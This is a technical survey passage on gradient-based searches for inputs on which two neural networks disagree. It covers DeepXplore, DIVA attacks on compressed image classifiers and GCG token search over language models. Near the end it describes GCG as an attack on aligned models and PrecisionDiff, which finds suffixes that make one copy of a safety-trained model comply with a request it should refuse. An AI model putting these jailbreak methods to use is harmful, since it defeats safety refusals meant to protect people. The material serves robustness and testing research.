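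A search can limit how much each pixel changes or require pixels to change together. A limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel, which people generally can't see, still leaves about 150,000 numbers free to vary in a modest color photograph. If every pixel must brighten or darken together, only one number is free, though the change can be large and obvious. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two kinds of change differ mathematically. A gradient is accurate only near the current input, so it predicts the effect of a small distortion well but does poorly with a rotation, which can change most pixels a lot. For rotations and similar changes, the paper recommends running the network on the altered image.

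### Steps and restarts

The search is slow if its steps are too small and can jump back and forth over the best point if they are too large. Pei and colleagues timed how long it took to find a first input on which the networks disagreed, using five step sizes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, it took 9.3 seconds at 0.01, 1.06 seconds at 10 and 6.66 seconds at 100. On handwritten digits, the smallest step was fastest, at 0.19 seconds, and on road images the step size made almost no difference. It is therefore worth trying a few sizes on each new pair of networks.

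With sign-based steps, $\alpha$ times the number of steps should be at least $2\epsilon$, so that a pixel can cross its whole permitted range if it first moves the wrong way. Hao and colleagues used $\epsilon = 8$, $\alpha = 1$ and up to 20 steps. On one network pair, their success rate reached 96.9% by step 11.

Tashiro and colleagues found that random starting points around an image gave nearly the same outputs, with an average distance of 0.38 between their logits, so random restarts add little variety to a search. They instead draw a random weight between $-1$ and 1 for each logit and spend two steps increasing the weighted sum before the main search begins. This raised the average distance to 6.41. Against one adversarially trained classifier (a network trained on adversarial examples to resist them), 20 such starts of 20 steps each cut accuracy to 44.45%. A tuned search with ordinary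 random starts used 450 times as many steps and cut it to 44.51%. They tested only single networks, but the method can be applied to a pair by drawing weights for both sets of logits.

### DeepXplore

DeepXplore, the system that Pei and colleagues built for differential testing of networks, takes a seed input that all the networks under test assign to the same class $c$, picks one network $F_j$ at random to be the odd one out, and climbs the gradient of

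$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

With two networks, the first two terms are the weighted probability gap. The last term is the output of a neuron $n$ that no test input has activated so far, and DeepXplore picks a new $n$ at each step. This term is meant to raise neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is nearly useless for networks because almost any input runs all the code. Ten random inputs reached 100% code coverage on every network tested, but never more than 34% neuron coverage.

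Three constraints kept the images realistic. The first let the search only brighten or darken the whole image, depending on the sign of the average gradient. The second confined changes to one small rectangle, as if something were covering part of the lens. The third allowed only several tiny dark patches, like dirt. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. To keep Android apps working, the search could only add entries to the manifest, a file that lists such things as the permissions an app requests.

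The tests covered fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, with 52 to 94,059 neurons per network. Each run started from 2,000 seeds. The image searches behind these counts could change only the lighting.

| Task | Networks | Divergent inputs found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
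| Steering from road images | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDFs | Two, three and four hidden layers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | Three small networks | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

On a laptop, DeepXplore took less than a second on average to find each divergent input. Pei and colleagues count all these inputs as erroneous behavior, but some of the images may not show real errors. The lighting rule limits the kind of change but not its size, so some seed images may have become too dark or washed out to have a right answer.

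They also measured how similar two networks can be before the search fails. They trained LeNet-1 on 60,000 digits for 10 epochs (passes through the data), then trained variants that each differed from it in one respect. For each variant, they averaged the number of steps the search took to find a first input on which the two networks disagreed, over 100 seeds.

| What differs | Smallest difference | | | Largest difference |
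|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 1: none within 1,000 steps | 100: 616.1 | 1,000: 503.7 | 10,000: 256.9 |
| Filters per convolutional layer | 1: 69.6 | 2: 53.9 | 3: 33.1 | 4: 18.7 |
| Training epochs | 5: 453.8 | 10: 433.9 | 20: 348.7 | 40: 210.0 |

The search also found nothing when there was no difference between the variants. This suggests that they started from the same random weights, since two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights normally disagree somewhere. A network with an extra filter can't have the same starting weights as one without it, which may partly explain why a difference of one filter made the search so much easier than a difference of 100 training samples did.

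The most interesting result for finding hidden behavior comes from a test on polluted training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on correct labels and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labeled 1. They searched for inputs that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to those inputs. This identified 95.6% of the mislabeled images. The test was easy because they knew which two classes to target and had a clean network for comparison. They also don't report how many correctly labeled images were flagged by mistake.

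Adding 100 divergent inputs to the digit training set, with labels chosen by majority vote among the networks, improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding 100 random or adversarial images.

### The case against neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues included neuron coverage because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same fault in slightly different forms. They tested this in three runs on MNIST, with and without the coverage term. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and cut the number of divergent inputs by 10% to 14%. But it increased what they call diversity, from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run and from 170.8 to 182.7 in the last.

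That is weak evidence of variety. The diversity score is the average distance between the divergent inputs and the seed they came from, and this search could change only the lighting. A higher score may just mean that the images got brighter or darker.

Later studies were mostly unfavorable to neuron coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) agreed with an earlier study by Yan and colleagues that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-driven ones. They also found that retraining on gradient-made examples didn't repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered, so the two approaches seem to find partly different faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) mostly found no statistically significant correlation between several coverage measures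 and the number of faults a test set exposes.

Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection to coverage. It makes sense for ordinary programs because a bug could be anywhere, but someone testing a classifier already knows to look for an input that changes the top answer. They ranked the same slightly distorted images by closeness to a wrong answer and by diversity. The top images in the first ranking consistently caused mistakes, while those in the second rarely did.

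Attempts to repair neuron coverage have had their own problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a 2023 measure that replaces the threshold with the variance of each neuron's outputs. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and $-10$, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and $-5$ lowers it to 62.5, so a larger test set can have lower coverage, which can't happen with the original threshold version. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

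Most of these studies tested whether coverage helps find one network's mistakes, not whether it makes the disagreements between two networks more varied. Still, the coverage term seems unnecessary, because varying the seeds and target classes is a more direct way to get varied results.

### DIVA and near-copy pairs

DIVA, an attack by Hao and colleagues on compressed networks, applies projected gradient ascent to the probability gap, with the original network as $A$ and the compressed copy as $B$. Hao and colleagues consider a company that runs thousands of compressed versions of a network on phones and cameras but checks suspicious inputs only on the original. An input that fools only the copy would pass the check.

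The experiments used three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, and a copy of each that stored weights as 8-bit integers (int8). All the relevant networks classified the 3,000 test photographs correctly before the attack. An attack succeeded if it made the copy give a wrong answer while the original was still right. The baseline was an ordinary attack on the copy alone, with the same limit of 8 brightness levels and the same 20 steps.

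| Attack | Weights the attacker has | Images separated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy alone | Copy | 30.2–50.9% |
| Joint objective | Original and copy | 92.3–97.0% |
| Joint objective, one stand-in | Copy | 71.1–96.2% |
| Joint objective, two stand-ins | Neither | 30.3–77.2% |

The baseline fooled the copy on at least 98.4% of images, but it usually fooled the original too. Even with the added requirement of keeping the original correct, the joint search fooled the copy almost as often, on 95.1% to 97.0% of images. It also produced much clearer disagreements. The two networks' confidence in the correct class differed by an average of 7.9 percentage points before any attack, 18.6 to 25 points after the baseline, and 56.6 to 72.4 points after the joint search.

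A larger weight $w$ on the copy's probability makes the search favor fooling the copy over preserving the original's answer. Success stayed fairly high for weights from 0.001 to 1, and the best value was 10 for ResNet50, 1 for MobileNet and 0.1 for DenseNet121.

When the original's weights were unavailable, Hao and colleagues trained a full-precision stand-in to imitate the copy, then ran the search on the stand-in and the copy. To train it, they used 12,811 photographs from ImageNet's training set. These weren't used to fine-tune the original but were probably part of its earlier training. When neither network's weights were available, the researchers built stand-ins for both, and the results were much less reliable. On a stricter measure, which required the copy's wrong answer to be outside the original's five most likely classes, the attack with two stand-ins did worse than the baseline.

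Pruned copies, in which small weights become zero, were even easier to separate from their originals. The joint search succeeded on at least 97.8% of images, including when the copies were also quantized. The baseline also did much better on pruned copies than on quantized ones, probably because pruning had changed the networks more. The pruned copies disagreed with their originals on 17.1% to 33.5% of images before any attack. In a separate test on face recognition, the joint search separated a network from its int8 copy on 98% of faces. The copy identified one altered photograph of Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original still recognized Cage.

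Apart from the security threat, these results show that agreement on ordinary test images is a poor guide to how near the closest disagreement is. The int8 copies agreed with their originals on over 90% of ordinary images, yet for more than nine in ten photographs that both networks classified correctly, there was an almost identical image on which they disagreed. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) supports this with a different search, which scores candidate images by how far the two outputs differ and whether they put either network into a new internal state. It succeeded every time on compressed classifiers, including some on which an older tool succeeded less than 90% of the time.

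The main exception was an adversarially trained ResNet50. Attacking only its copy separated the pair on 10.5% of images, and the joint search with a weight of 5 separated it on 12.8%. A weight of 1.5 worked best, beating the copy-only attack by 10.1% (presumably percentage points, which would make the rate about 21%). The copy was still easy to fool, since both attacks cut its accuracy to about 22%, but it was hard to fool without also fooling the original. Hao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training brings the two models' decision boundaries closer together.

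### Why similar networks can still be separated

DeepXplore needed more steps as networks became more similar and failed when they differed by one training sample. DIVA made near-copies disagree almost every time within 20 steps. These findings are compatible because similarity shrinks the regions where networks disagree without necessarily moving those regions far from ordinary images. An attack on one network tends to pass through such a region and end where both networks are wrong, while a joint objective rewards stopping inside the region.

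The allowed changes probably explain much of the contrast. Let $d$ be the correct class's logit lead over some other class in $A$ minus the same lead in $B$, and let $r_i$ be the rate at which $d$ changes with pixel value $i$. If each pixel value can move independently by up to $\epsilon$, $d$ can change by about $\epsilon \sum_i |r_i|$. If all values must move by the same amount, $d$ can change by only about $\epsilon\,|\sum_i r_i|$, because the positive and negative rates mostly cancel. With 150,000 values, rates of size 0.00001 with random signs and $\epsilon = 8$, $d$ can change by about 12 when the values move independently, but typically by only about 0.03 when they move together. DeepXplore's similarity test allowed only lighting changes, so its failure on the most similar pair doesn't show that a search over individual pixels would also fail.

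The pairs also differed in how similar their two networks were. Quantization alters nearly every weight, while removing one digit image from a training set of 60,000 may barely change the trained network. Running both searches on the same series of increasingly similar pairs would show how much each factor contributes, but nobody has done this.

### Searching through an image generator

Recent work often searches over the inputs to an image generator instead of over pixels, so that the results look like objects or faces even after large changes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) did this for all six pairs of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. It used the generator BigGAN, which turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of classes into an image. The search adjusted 130 numbers to make one network confident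 in one class and the other confident in a different class.

The search used an evolutionary method instead of gradients. In each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 candidates and used the statistics of the better ones to draw the next 22. This method works on networks whose gradients are misleading and on networks that outsiders can query but not download. It is practical when searching over 130 numbers, but would be far harder with 150,000 pixel values.

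For each pair of networks and each of 56 ordered pairs of classes, Reznik and colleagues ran eight searches from random starts and tried to keep three images. This produced 991 of the 1,008 images they wanted, and extra runs supplied the rest. An image qualified if each network preferred its own target class to the other's, so a network's top answer could in principle have been a third class. Sixty people then chose between the two target classes. They mostly agreed with one another, but each network matched them only about half the time, even on images that everyone classified the same way.

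Adversarial training made DIVA's near-copies hard to separate when each pixel could change by at most 8 brightness levels, but independently trained networks disagreed on many inputs further from natural images. Adversarial training therefore doesn't make networks inseparable in general.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) used gradients in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They compared six networks with the same architecture but different training, using the dissimilarity each network assigned to pairs of faces. On random frontal faces, no network matched people's judgments significantly better than another. Clear differences appeared on faces optimized by gradient ascent through a face generator to make the networks' predictions diverge. To keep the images face-like, the search either restricted the generator's inputs or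 added a face detector's score to the objective. It also averaged the objective over slightly shifted copies of each image before every step, so that the result wouldn't depend on exact pixel positions. The researchers still had to discard sets of faces with visible flaws.

A large disagreement between two networks may come from the random start of one training run rather than from the difference under study. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues trained each network three times from different random starts. Their objective was high only if one instance's predictions were closer to those of a second instance of the same network than to those of any rival, and they held out the third instance to check the result. This is their best idea, and it applies to any independent pair of networks. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained version of each network and acknowledge that they couldn't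 tell whether a disagreement came from the random start.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses the same approach to create a dataset of digit images. It guides an image generator toward images that two networks classify differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7.

Less evidence exists for models that combine text and images. *PromptSplit* (2026) compared text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky, on 30,000 existing captions and identified the kinds of prompt for which their images differed most. It did not use gradients to search for new prompts, so it can't show how well such a search would work.

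### How a failing search looks

It helps to record both networks' probabilities at every step as well as $D$, because different failures can leave the same low final value.

If the objective is flat, $D$ and both outputs hardly change, even though sign-based steps still change the image by the full step size. The usual causes are a saturated softmax and nearly identical outputs, and the fixes are to switch to logits or perturb the input randomly. If the objective stays flat across several choices of objective and many starting points, the networks may agree throughout the region searched, though only formal verification could confirm that.

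When a search oscillates, $D$ alternates between two values. Suppose the input is a single brightness $x$, and the car probability is $1/(1+e^{-100(0.52-x)})$ in $A$ and $1/(1+e^{-100(0.50-x)})$ in $B$. The top answers differ only between 0.50 and 0.52, and $p_A - p_B$ peaks at 0.46 in the middle of that range. A search that starts at 0.45 with steps of 0.1 moves to 0.55, where the gradient points back, and then returns to 0.45, so $D$ alternates between 0.006 and 0.04 indefinitely. With steps of 0.02, the search reaches the peak in three moves. Halving the step size whenever $D$ stops improving guards against oscillation with little extra compute. This is especially useful when the networks are near-copies, because their regions of disagreement may be very thin.

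When both networks change their answers together, their probabilities for the original class both fall and $D$ stays small. This usually happened when only the quantized copy was attacked, and it happened for most images on the adversarially trained pair. Lowering $w$ helps preserve $A$'s answer, and stopping earlier can catch a brief disagreement before $A$'s answer changes too. If neither helps, a different target class or a larger allowed change to the input may.

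## Searching over the tokens of a language model

Projected gradient ascent doesn't carry over directly to text, because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and everything after this lookup is differentiable. A program can therefore compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to an embedding and take a step along it, just as with pixels. But the resulting vector isn't the embedding of any token, so it can't be typed as part of a prompt. Rounding to the nearest token doesn't help much, because after a small step the nearest token is usually the original one.

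Testing every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Even testing every change to a single token would take 640,000 runs of both models for one step. A practical compromise is to use the gradient to choose a few changes to test.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used it to make a single model begin its answer with chosen text.

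GCG treats each token as a one-hot list, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the model's table of embeddings picks out the token's embedding, so the chain rule can carry the gradient back one stage further, to the one-hot list. If $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $h_i$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding at position $i$, the entry for $v$ is

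$$g_i[v] = E_v \cdot h_i.$$

Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ moves the 1 from $a$'s place to $b$'s, so the gradient predicts that the objective will change by $g_i[b] - g_i[a]$. One backward pass therefore gives a prediction for all 640,000 changes at once. The predictions are rough, because swapping a token is a large jump. GCG uses them only to draw up a shortlist. When the goal is to raise an objective, it works as follows:

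1. Compute $g_i$ for every position the search may change.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the largest entries.
3. Make $B$ copies of the current prompt. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all $B$ copies and compute the objective exactly.
5. Make the best copy the current prompt and return to step 1.

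Choosing positions at random in step 3 improved the results. An older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position per step and tests replacements only there. When Zou's team tried to make the model Vicuna-7B produce 100 chosen texts exactly, GCG succeeded on 88 and AutoPrompt on 25.

GCG replaces the current prompt with the best copy in step 5, even when that copy is worse. It therefore makes sense to save the best prompt found so far, as the variant in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) does.

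None of the five steps depends on what the objective measures. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, used GCG to match a pattern of internal activations instead of a text. The pattern came from a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes a model answer in German when added to its activations. GCG found strings of tokens that had almost the same effect without needing access to the activations while the model was answering. The objective can just as easily be a divergence between two models.

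### The same steps on two models

Suppose that $A$ and $B$ have the same vocabulary. The prompt affects $D$ through both models, so the gradient has two parts:

$$g_i[v] = E^A_v \cdot h^A_i + E^B_v \cdot h^B_i,$$

where $h^A_i$ and $h^B_i$ are the gradients of $D$ with respect to each model's own embedding at position $i$. The two models' embeddings can differ in length and meaning, because each product is a single number per token. If $D$ contains a minus sign, as the probability gap does, the second part already includes it.

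The search runs a backward pass through each model, adds the two resulting lists of token scores, and shortlists the $k$ tokens with the highest totals at each position. It then samples $B$ single-token changes from these shortlists, runs both models on each changed input, and keeps the change with the highest exact $D$.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has four words and the prompt has one changeable word, currently "cat". The objective $D$ is the gap between the two models' probabilities of answering "yes", and its current value is 0.05. The predicted $D$ for a replacement word is 0.05 plus that word's summed gradient minus the summed gradient for "cat".

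| Word | Gradient through $A$ | Gradient through $B$ | Sum | Predicted $D$ | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | Exact $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (current) | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| sun | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| tax | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

With $k = 2$, the shortlist is "sun" and "tax". The gradient ranks "sun" first, but exact scoring shows that "sun" barely helps, because it raises $B$'s probability along with $A$'s. The search therefore moves to "tax". With $k = 1$, it would have moved to "sun" and ended up with a gap of 0.08. The search never tests "dog", and in a real vocabulary it will also leave some excellent replacements untested.

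When one model is a near copy of the other, the two parts of the gradient nearly cancel, as they do for images, so the earlier advice about 32-bit arithmetic also applies.

### When the tokenizers differ

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and separately developed models usually have different tokenizers. One may treat "unbelievable" as a single token, while another splits it into "un", "believ" and "able". The two gradient lists then can't be meaningfully added, because they have different lengths, their entries refer to different tokens, and the fifth position for $A$ may be the seventh for $B$.

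One way around this is to build the changeable part of the prompt only from strings that are single tokens in both vocabularies, as many common short words are. The search can then match the two models' entries by string and add them. This restriction excludes many tokens, possibly including rare ones on which the models differ most.

Another option is to take the shortlist from $A$'s gradient at one step and from $B$'s at the next, and to have both models score every candidate as text, each using its own tokenizer. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided version, in which only one model's gradient supplies the shortlist but both models score the candidates. This can work because exact scoring weeds out replacements like "sun" that shift both models' outputs together. It probably wastes more candidates than a joint shortlist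 would, since the second model has no influence on the shortlist. When no gradients are available, the paper's method replaces whole words at random, which avoids tokenizers.

All of these methods need a re-tokenization check, even when the two models share a tokenizer. If the search puts the token "ball" after the token "foot", the tokenizer may produce the single token "football" when someone enters the prompt as text. The model then receives a different input from the one the search scored, and the disagreement may disappear. To prevent this, the search can convert each candidate to text, tokenize it again, and discard it if the tokens have changed.

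Each chat model also has its own template of special markers that goes around the user's text, and some templates add default instructions. Each model should get its usual template, because giving $B$ the template meant for $A$ would create disagreements that no user would see.

### How much of the answer to compare

An image classifier gives one set of probabilities per input, but a language model gives a new set after every token it writes, so the searcher has to decide how much of the answer $D$ should cover.

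Comparing the models' predictions for the next token, which is the first token of the answer, takes the least compute because it needs only one run of each model. Any objective from the earlier table works if the vocabularies match. But the first token is often trivial. If $A$ begins with "Sure" and $B$ with "Certainly", the divergence can be close to its maximum even if the rest of their answers is the same. Next-token divergence therefore suits questions with one-word answers much better than open-ended ones.

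A second choice is to score a fixed continuation $c$, which the searcher picks in advance. A model's probability for $c$ is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before it, and one run yields all of them. The obvious objective is the log-probability ratio, $\log P_A(c|x) - \log P_B(c|x)$, but it can be high even when neither model would realistically write $c$. For example, if $A$ gives $c$ a probability of $10^{-20}$ and $B$ gives it $10^{-40}$, the log ratio is 46. A safer objective follows the controversiality score and rewards inputs that make one text likely from $A$ and a different text likely from $B$. However, the searcher must choose both texts in advance, which makes this objective unsuitable for finding behavior that nobody has thought of.

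The third choice compares whole answers without fixing any of them. Its natural measure is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over answers. Nobody can list all possible answers, but the divergence is an average over answers that $A$ gives, so a sample is enough to estimate it. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, estimate a divergence of this kind between two prompts given to one model. With two models and one prompt $x$, the same estimator is

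$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(A\|B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\log P_A(d_j|x) - \log P_B(d_j|x)\big],$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are answers sampled from $A$. The program has $A$ write $n$ answers, has both models compute the log-probability of each one, and averages the differences.

Suppose four sampled answers have log-probabilities of −12, −15.5, −9 and −14 under $A$, and −13, −15, −17 and −16 under $B$. The differences are 1, −0.5, 8 and 2, so the estimated divergence is their average, 2.6. One difference is negative, which is normal for a single answer even though the true divergence can't be negative. The third answer contributes 8 of the total 10.5. Without it, the estimate would be 0.8, so four samples are far too few. Melamed and colleagues used 100 answers per prompt in their main experiments.

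This estimator also works when the models use different tokenizers, because each model can score the same text in its own tokens. The scores are slightly too low because a text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, and the program counts only the standard one. This matters little for ordinary answers.

Melamed and colleagues used GCG to search for agreement between prompts. They sampled answers to a readable prompt, then looked for another prompt that made those answers as likely as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the estimated divergence. For a prompt that asked for a description of star formation, GCG found a garbled string with a divergence of 4.4 from the original, while a fluent paraphrase by GPT-4 had a divergence of 16.3. Across 100 prompts given to Vicuna-7B, GCG beat GPT-4's version 92% of the time when it started from that version, but only 54% when it started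 from arbitrary tokens. Starting from readable text evidently makes the search much easier, at least for this objective.

In the paper's five detailed examples, a sensible paraphrase changed one model's answers by 12.9 to 19.4. Answer-level divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of only 0.05 per token comes to 15 over a 300-token answer. A divergence of 15 between two different models may therefore be normal. Dividing by the answer's length and measuring a control pair on the same prompts both make the value easier to interpret.

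Maximizing this divergence between two models is harder than what Melamed and colleagues did. Their samples came from a prompt that never changed, so they could draw them once. In a two-model search the samples come from the prompt under construction, and changing the prompt changes which answers $A$ gives. Writing $r(d)$ for the log-probability ratio of answer $d$, the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathrm{KL}(A\|B) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim A}\big[\,r(d)\,\nabla \log P_A(d|x) - \nabla \log P_B(d|x)\,\big].$$

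The first term makes $A$ more likely to give answers that have low probability under $B$. The second makes $A$'s current answers less likely under $B$. A program that treats the samples as fixed loses the first term's effect on which answers appear, and is left mostly with the second term's effect.

Scoring candidates also takes a lot of compute. With 512 candidates and 100 answers each, one step would need 51,200 generated answers. Scoring all the candidates on answers sampled from the current prompt, then drawing fresh samples only for the most promising few, would take less. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes a version of GCG for one model that generates new answers at every step and uses them for both the gradient and the scoring, so an answer-level search is at least workable.

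### Continuous relaxations

Some methods update continuous values instead of choosing a replacement token at each step. PEZ, as Akar describes it, keeps a continuous vector for each position. At each step it rounds these vectors to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at the rounded prompt, and uses it to update the unrounded vectors. Small updates can accumulate until a vector rounds to a different token. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass per model, while GCG needs hundreds of forward passes, but PEZ never tests a replacement before making it. In Zou's comparison, PEZ didn't produce any of the 100 chosen texts exactly, and neither did GBDA, which optimizes a probability for each token at each position.

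A search over two models also needs a relaxation that both can use. A vector in $A$'s embedding space has no meaning in $B$'s, but a set of weights over a shared vocabulary, such as 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", works for both because each model can mix its own embeddings in those proportions. GBDA's kind of relaxation therefore suits a pair better than PEZ's, though the evidence from single models gives little reason to expect good prompts from either.

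A search can also skip the rounding and optimize a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that need not match any tokens. Akar uses soft prompts to estimate how well an objective could be met without the token constraint, and they could do the same for a divergence search. Every real prompt is also a soft prompt, so the largest divergence over soft prompts is at least as large as the largest over real ones. If a thorough soft search finds little disagreement, a token search is unlikely to find more. But a large disagreement on a soft prompt doesn't mean a real prompt can produce one, because the search may have found vectors that don't correspond to any text.

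In *SOMA*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a soft prompt to find where a small model's answers differ from a large one's. They want the small model to take over long conversations to save compute. They have gradients only for the small model, and the large model accepts only text, so they replace each vector of the soft prompt with its nearest token before giving the prompt to the large model. They then split the large model's answer into tokens with the small model's tokenizer and adjust the soft prompt to make that answer improbable under the small model.

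Two details of the objective would be useful in other searches. It penalizes the small model's probability on tokens whose embeddings are close to those of the large model's tokens, so that choosing a synonym doesn't count as disagreement. It also rewards spread-out probabilities in the small model, because otherwise the search can reduce that model to repeating a few common words, which is a large but uninteresting disagreement.

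Cheng's setup is flawed as a comparison of models because the small model gets the exact vectors while the large one gets a rounded version. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the rounding. This does little harm in SOMA, which uses the soft prompt only to choose training examples and then discards it. A search meant to produce divergent inputs would have to run both models again on the rounded text.

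### Readable prompts

GCG's prompts usually look like debris, with fragments of code, several languages and stray punctuation run together. That makes it hard to tell what the models are disagreeing about. The standard remedy is a fluency penalty, which changes the objective to

$$D(x) + \gamma \log P(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt itself and $\gamma$ sets how much readability counts. In a two-model search, a third model should probably supply $P$. If $A$ supplied it, the search would lean toward prompts that only $A$ finds natural.

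When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty, the prompts had fewer strange tokens, but they matched the original prompt's behavior better than the unpenalized ones in only 30% of comparisons. Restricting the vocabulary to tokens that occur in ordinary English, which removed about 15,000 of 32,000 tokens, did not make the results worse. The prompts still weren't readable, but they contained fewer special characters. This restriction seems a sensible default for English prompts, unless the search is for a trigger that might itself be an odd string.

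Akar tries a third approach. Midway through the search, another language model rewrites the garbled string as fluent text. GCG then continues from that text, but nothing keeps the string readable in later steps.

Both of Melamed's results come from a search for agreement within one model. A fluency penalty may hinder a search for divergence between two models more, because models trained on similar text should agree most on text that resembles their training data.

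### Experiments on pairs of language models

Few experiments send gradients through two independently trained language models, and the nearest precedents each lack part of that setup.

The oldest of them, *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022), extends the controversial images described earlier to text. It compares the probabilities that nine models assign to sentences, rather than their answers to prompts. The models range from counts of word pairs and triples to GPT-2 and four other transformers. Starting from a natural eight-word sentence, the researchers replaced words one after another to make the sentence less probable under one of two models while keeping it at least as probable as the original under the other. They then swapped the models' roles and started again from the same sentence.

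One search began with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". Changing its words to lower its probability under GPT-2, without lowering it under ELECTRA, produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Swapping the two models' roles produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". GPT-2 and ELECTRA disagree about which of the new sentences is more likely.

This design needs no calibration between the two models, because each only has to rank two sentences. The condition on the second model is also stricter than a weighted sum, which would let a large drop under one model offset a smaller drop under the other.

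A hundred English speakers then judged which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. On randomly paired natural sentences, the nine models predicted these judgments about equally well. On the optimized pairs, their accuracy differed clearly, and the three weakest did far worse than chance. GPT-2 did best but still made mistakes. For example, it gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log-probability of −40, compared with −65 for "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence, and RoBERTa also gave it the higher probability.

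In another test, people chose between a natural sentence and an altered version to which a model gave at least as high a probability. They tended to prefer the natural one, and every model did worse than chance at predicting their choices. So the search exposed errors in even the best model, including when it was paired with a much weaker one. This suggests the search may be useful even when the only available second model is poor. But all nine models are old and small by current standards, and the sentences were only eight words long.

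PrecisionDiff follows the two-model version of GCG most closely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, built it to compare two copies of one model that run in different number formats, an extreme case of a near-copy pair. For each of 50 requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, they searched for an added string of tokens that would make one copy refuse and the other comply. They used a fixed-continuation objective, with a typical refusal opening as the target for one copy and a typical compliance opening for the other.

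At each step, the program added the gradients from the two copies and averaged the sum with those from earlier steps to smooth out noise. It shortlisted 256 tokens per position, scored 512 candidates on both copies, and kept the best. With up to 500 steps, it separated copies in two 16-bit floating-point formats, BF16 and FP16, on 68% to 96% of requests, depending on the model. It separated 16-bit and 8-bit integer copies on at least 98%. A shorter comparison on BF16 and FP16 copies shows how much the joint search contributed:

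| Method, up to 200 steps | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| Random mutation guided by a standard testing tool | 8% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| GCG on one copy | 50% | 8% |
| GCG on both copies | 72% | 68% |

The pattern matches DIVA's results on images, and the advantage of the joint search is especially large on Llama-2.

The search can separate even such similar copies because of the objective it minimizes, $-\log p - \log q$. Here $p$ is the probability that one copy gives to its target, and $q$ is the probability that the other copy gives to the contrasting target. If the copies were identical, $p + q$ couldn't exceed 1, and the smallest possible loss would be $2\log 2$, about 1.39, at $p = q = 1/2$. For near-copies, the search therefore leads to a prompt on which the model is evenly split between refusing and complying, where a tiny rounding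 difference can determine which it does. Unlike KL, this objective has a useful gradient even when the two outputs coincide. If the loss, summed over all the tokens of both targets, falls below 1.39, the copies' probabilities must differ.

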